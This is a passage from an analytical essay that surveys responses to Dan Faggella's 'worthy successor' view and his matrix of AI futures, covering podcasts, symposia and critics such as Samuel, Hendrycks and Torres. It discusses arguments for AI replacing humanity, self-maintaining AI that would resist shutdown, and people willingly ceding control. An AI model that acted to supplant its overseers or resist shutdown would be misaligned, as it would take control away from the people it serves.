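The podcast still includes people who reject Faggella's view. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, is more welcoming to AI successors than Faggella is. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a talk in which he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. He thinks people will inevitably augment themselves with technology, cautions against giving AI agents an inferior status, and believes humans should not resist the rise of AI.

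Even if Sutton is right about slavery, it does not follow that AI should inherit the future. An AI might have a right to freedom but no claim to direct the course of life, just as freeing a prisoner does not put him in charge of the country. Faggella's test concerns the claim to direct the course of life. Sutton's argument also depends on whether AI systems have interests that slavery would harm, which again raises the problem of telling whether they are conscious.

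The economist Robin Hanson questions the baseline people use to judge an AI successor. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. Grace thinks it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson replies that human values have changed greatly through history and should keep changing even without AI. He asks whether people fear AI because it would speed up the change or because it would make the change different in kind.

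This is a good challenge to anyone who assumes that refusing AI would preserve today's values. Our descendants in a thousand years might find our values as strange as we find those of a medieval court. But Grace can answer that human descendants would probably still love their children and feel pain, because they would inherit much the same bodies and brains, while an AI might share none of this. She can also accept that drift among humans is normal and still regard it as a loss.

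Aaronson disagrees with Faggella about whether a successor's values would make sense to us. He reports that Faggella expected a future AGI's morals to be as incomprehensible to people as human morals are to a sea snail, and thought people should accept this. Aaronson suggested that the Golden Rule, to treat others as one would wish to be treated, might be a moral universal that all thriving civilisations come to agree on, much as they would agree that 5 is prime. He added in the comments that he was not confident of this and only wanted the possibility considered. He also noted that although humans are the only animals known to grasp complex numbers, this does not show that humans invented them.

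Faggella replied under the post that the Golden Rule is mostly "a mammalian thing" and probably has no strong counterpart in minds vastly beyond ours. He hoped Aaronson was right, because a fundamental moral truth might protect people from AGI, but he was not optimistic.

Aaronson's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that if the morality of our AI or cyborg descendants will be utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future and would rather just enjoy life. This is a problem for Faggella's definition, since a person can hardly "gladly prefer" the rule of a mind whose values they cannot understand. Faggella could say that people need to recognise only a few general traits, such as consciousness and creativity, and leave the rest to the successor. But a conscious and endlessly inventive mind could also be cruel, so those two traits would not be enough for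 most people to hand over the future.

In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella describes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea of a successor as a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom rather than a single entity. AI would be a set of tools that help people think more clearly, do better philosophy and stay truer to what is actually good. Its people could later decide whether to create posthuman minds, once they understood consciousness and value better than anyone does now.

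That would give Faggella a possible condition for moving from B2 to B3, which is that people are wise enough to judge a successor. He did not specify one in 2024. With this condition, he and Carlsmith could support many of the same policies for decades. They might still disagree if the wiser civilisation considered the matter carefully and chose to remain human.

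## How others have responded, 2024 to 2026

People have commented much less on the matrix than on the idea of a worthy successor. A web search for its full name finds no detailed criticism, though people may discuss it on forums or podcasts under a shorter name. The two clearest responses come from podcasters who interviewed Faggella soon after the Panama summit.

### Two podcasts on the matrix

David Wood and Calum Chace, the hosts of London Futurists, liked the matrix because it shows a much wider set of choices than accelerationist or doomer. They think people need as many choices as they can get while AI is becoming harder to understand and control. Zimmer's seven steps would earn the same praise, so the praise does little to support Faggella's particular axes.

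Koetsier called the matrix a tool for rational discussion and tried it out. He put William Gibson's cyberpunk fiction at C3, where all kinds of AI develop freely. Then the possibility that AGI might annihilate humanity led him to A1. But so much AI was already open source that he doubted anyone could enforce A1, and he later said he saw no hope of controlling the technology. The exercise brought out his reasons quickly, as Faggella intended. But those reasons mixed what he might want with what he thought possible, and the rows cover only what people want. Someone who would like strict control but considers it hopeless could honestly pick A1 or a lower row.

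All three hosts had heard Faggella speak in Panama, and Wood is an adviser to SingularityNET, whose chief executive was the summit's lead organiser. Their approval is weak evidence that the matrix would help people who distrust each other, such as a startup founder and a regulator.

### The San Francisco symposium

In 2025 Faggella invited about 100 people to a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". WIRED reported on it, and other outlets summarised the WIRED article. Tangermann quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella said his guests included the founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and most of the important philosophers of AGI.

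The writer Ginevera Davis argued that building human values into AI may be futile, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), a summary for corporate lawyers in Today's General Counsel. She proposed "cosmic alignment", designing AI to pursue values beyond present human understanding. It is hard to see how a designer would check the result, because people might not be able to tell an AI that had discovered a higher good from one that had gone wrong.

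The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson warned that creating AI without understanding consciousness may leave people with entities they can neither control nor trust. Even someone who wants a successor could take this as a reason to slow down.

Faggella closed the event by calling for "axiological cosmism", his term for designing successors that can discover new kinds of meaning and value (axiology is the study of value). He wanted these successors to be conscious and autopoietic, meaning able to produce and maintain themselves as a living cell does. He also called the race to AGI reckless and said the people in it were not thinking hard enough about morality. Autopoiesis makes that warning more pressing, because an AI that maintained itself would probably be harder to shut down if it turned out to be unworthy.

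Today's General Counsel remarked that Faggella did not acknowledge climate change or threats to democracy. He would presumably answer that deciding whether to create godlike AI matters more than either.

### The New York symposium

Faggella held another symposium, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described it in *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, published by Vox in May 2026.

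One speaker, the former US congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be a tool that allows people to flourish, and that this was a real option. Faggella called him brave and told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Carson disputed the weakest part of Faggella's case, the assumption that humanity cannot avoid having a successor. But Carson would still have to explain how governments could make every company and country keep AI a tool as it became more capable.

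Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a torch that humanity carries, and said humanity may not be its best carrier. He suggested that if AI could take it much further, and experience kinds of bliss and value that people cannot imagine, perhaps people should let it.

Faggella's guests wanted different things. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that people should merge with AI and then let it direct its own evolution and theirs, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI because it has learned from human writing. This is a poor argument by Faggella's own standard, under which a machine that felt nothing would not be a worthy successor, even if it preserved human writing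 as a library does.

Samuel says successionism is no longer a fringe view. She points to the people who attended the event from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But attendance does not prove agreement, since Carson and Samuel attended too, and Faggella himself thought the gathering was almost unique. Samuel also cites the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who have publicly embraced effective accelerationism. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, wants advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. An investor could easily like Verdon's views on speed and regulation without sharing his indifference to whether humans survive.

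She worries that several rich technologists who favour succession also want to escape democratic government, through space colonies or privately run cities, and have become close to the Trump administration. This is not Faggella's stated position, because he wants international oversight of AI.

### What Samuel wants instead

Samuel mainly objects that value is always value to someone. She argues that no cosmic judge ranks species, and that humans are valuable to themselves. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, she and the host, Sean Illing, also discuss how successionists borrow from religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. This borrowing may explain some of successionism's appeal, but it doesn't refute the view, since many secular ideas about human equality also have religious roots.

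She is also dissatisfied with the usual defence of humanity, which locates value in fixed human traits and allows technology to cure people but not enhance them. She cites Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* as an example. She replies that humans have always changed. Farming changed our diet and so the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now changing what we pay attention to. She wants a new humanism that addresses the successionists' question of what our species should become and helps people decide which changes to accept and which to refuse.

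Faggella has a good answer to Samuel's main objection. A conscious successor would also be someone, so its life could have value to it. Her principle rules out an unconscious AI that fills the galaxy, which Faggella also dreads, but not a galaxy of blissful minds.

To resist that, Samuel could add that people have no duty to give way to beings who do not yet exist. Most of us accept, similarly, that a couple who decide against having a child wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy. Faggella could reply that he is asking which future contains the most value, which is a separate question from who would be wronged. No discovery about AI is likely to settle this, because two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether they had a reason to bring it about.

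Samuel can reject replacement without winning that argument, though. Humans could create posthuman minds without dying out themselves. If those minds could fill whole galaxies, they would lose almost nothing by leaving one planet to humans. To justify replacement, Faggella would need to show that the two cannot coexist or that humans would waste something important by staying. His prediction that humanity will fade out does not show that this would be good.

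### Evolution and potentia

Hendrycks attacks successionism on different grounds in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His targets include Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, another leading AI scientist, who has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation. Hendrycks thinks they confuse evolution with progress and goodness. He argues that even if evolution tends towards machines that outcompete us, we have no duty to welcome them.

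This counts against Faggella's habit of extrapolating from amino acids to humans to something even richer. Evolution produced human consciousness, but it also produced tapeworms, which lost many of their ancestors' abilities and thrive without them. But Faggella has a reply that a cruder successionist lacks, because his criteria for a worthy successor let him reject whatever wins the competition.

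Hendrycks adds that successionists have no reason to hurry, even by their own values. He estimates that slowing AI down would lose them the chance to colonise at most a few galaxies a year, out of billions, while a careless start could ruin the whole project. Faggella largely agrees, so this argument works better against Verdon.

Attempts to reduce value to a single quantity tend to give absurd results when that quantity is maximised. Someone who valued complexity above all, for example, would have to admire random noise, because on one standard mathematical definition nothing is more complex than a random string of digits. If Faggella wants as much potentia as possible, he needs to explain why maximising it would not be equally absurd. A sympathetic reader could say that he means an open-ended growth of abilities, not a quantity to maximise. That reading avoids the absurdity but makes it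 harder to say which of two possible successors has more potentia.

Some of Faggella's readers are unsure what he means by potentia. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to be something like the spark of life and calls Faggella's view mystical. Faggella uses the word more concretely, for the abilities of living things. Shapiro no longer believes that AI is humanity's successor, but still finds the arguments compelling, because nothing in science or engineering requires humans to remain superior to machines. That is true, but it shows only that machines could surpass us, not that we would be obliged to give way to them.

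### Transformed humans or separate machines

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres complains that writers such as Samuel make the problem look too small. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to replace our species. They want to become those posthumans themselves, with enhanced bodies or uploaded minds. Torres's examples include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that uploading might one day help humanity to transcend its physical limits. Faggella's guests in New York included people on both sides of this division.

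Torres recognises that a person can want posthumans to exist without wanting them to replace humans, but considers such coexistence wholly implausible. Torres expects that our species would soon die out, because ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans in charge and would use up resources they wanted.

If this prediction is right, it is a serious warning, but it doesn't show that these people want extinction. Amodei discusses uploading as a possibility that carries risks, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out. The prediction is also open to doubt. People keep parks, pets and old buildings that they could replace with something more useful, and posthumans who had once been human might care about those who stayed behind, though nobody knows whether they would or for how long.

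### People who expect succession without wanting it

In her November essay *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large lab. He expected a superintelligence to rule over people permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He would have preferred a different outcome, but he thought that nobody could stop this one and that it was better than everyone dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and had already found the attitude common there. She objects that even the optimistic visions of life after AGI leave people little room to determine their own future.

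The lab employee agrees with much of Faggella's forecast but doesn't share his enthusiasm. His resigned acceptance of succession could still help bring it about, because people who think an outcome is inevitable have little reason to resist it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats this kind of surrender as a risk in its own right, since an ideology might persuade humanity to let AI set its goals. Technical safeguards wouldn't help much if people handed over control willingly. The paper cites Faggella as one of the more nuanced successionists because he opposes human torment and destruction, but notes that he remains open to digital species replacing us.

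In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so ideas that present replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable spread because they relieve the pain. Faggella explains his opponents' views in a similar way with his remark about executives and their lake houses. Both explanations may be partly right, but a comforting belief can still be true, so neither shows whether succession would be good.

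### Would the matrix help them?

The matrix's columns would separate some of the positions in this debate. Pope Leo, as Samuel describes him, is close to preservation, since he accepts cures but not enhancement. Samuel is nearer to progression, because she is open to changing the species but wants value to stay based on what people care about. Carson, who wants AI to be a tool, is also nearer to progression. Faggella belongs in ascension. Samuel counts both him and Verdon as successionists, but the rows would separate them, because Verdon wants speed and Faggella wants coordination. These placements are interpretations, as none of the critics has chosen a cell.

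The matrix would be less useful to Torres, because column 3 can include both people who want to upload humanity and people who want separate machines to inherit the Earth. The label that Torres dislikes also fails to distinguish between these two groups.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts people by what they predict rather than what they want. Its "extinction doctrine" covers those who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or lose its power for good. Yampolskiy and Faggella would both be close to that doctrine, though they are at opposite ends of the matrix. Teslo's lab employee might fit there too, and his cell in the matrix would depend on whether he named the future he wanted or the best one he thought he could get.

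*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, which is closer to Faggella's habit of asking people what led them to their cell. On whether AI will be humanity's protector or its successor, five speakers argued that superintelligence could solve threats such as nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and four argued that machines could carry life from Earth into space. Someone can accept both arguments and still want humans to stay in charge, so accepting them would not by itself place anyone in column 3.

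Carson and Faggella would probably gain the most from examining their reasons this way. If Faggella became convinced that governments could keep AI a tool, he would have to defend succession as a choice, without saying that it was coming anyway. Carson wants no successor, but he might start to care which one people got if he became convinced that governments could not keep AI a tool.
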